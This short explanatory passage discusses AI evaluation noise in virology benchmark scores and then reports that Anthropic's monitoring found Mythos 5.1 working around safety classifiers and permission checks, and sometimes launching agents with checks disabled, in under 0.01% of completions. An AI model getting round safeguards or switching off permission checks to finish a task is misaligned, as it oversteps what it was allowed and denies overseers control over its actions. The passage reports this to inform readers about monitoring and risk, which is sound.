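Small differences between models can come from the test itself. Anthropic recently updated its software for virology questions that include images. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic rightly treats these differences as meaningless for its biological threshold.

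The 0.01% figure also comes from a real case. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks, and very occasionally launching other agents with permission checks switched off. It reports that this happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs) and that the model was trying to finish the user's task. A rate of 0.01% would mean 10,000 cases in 100 million completions, or 20,000 if the monitors caught only half of them.
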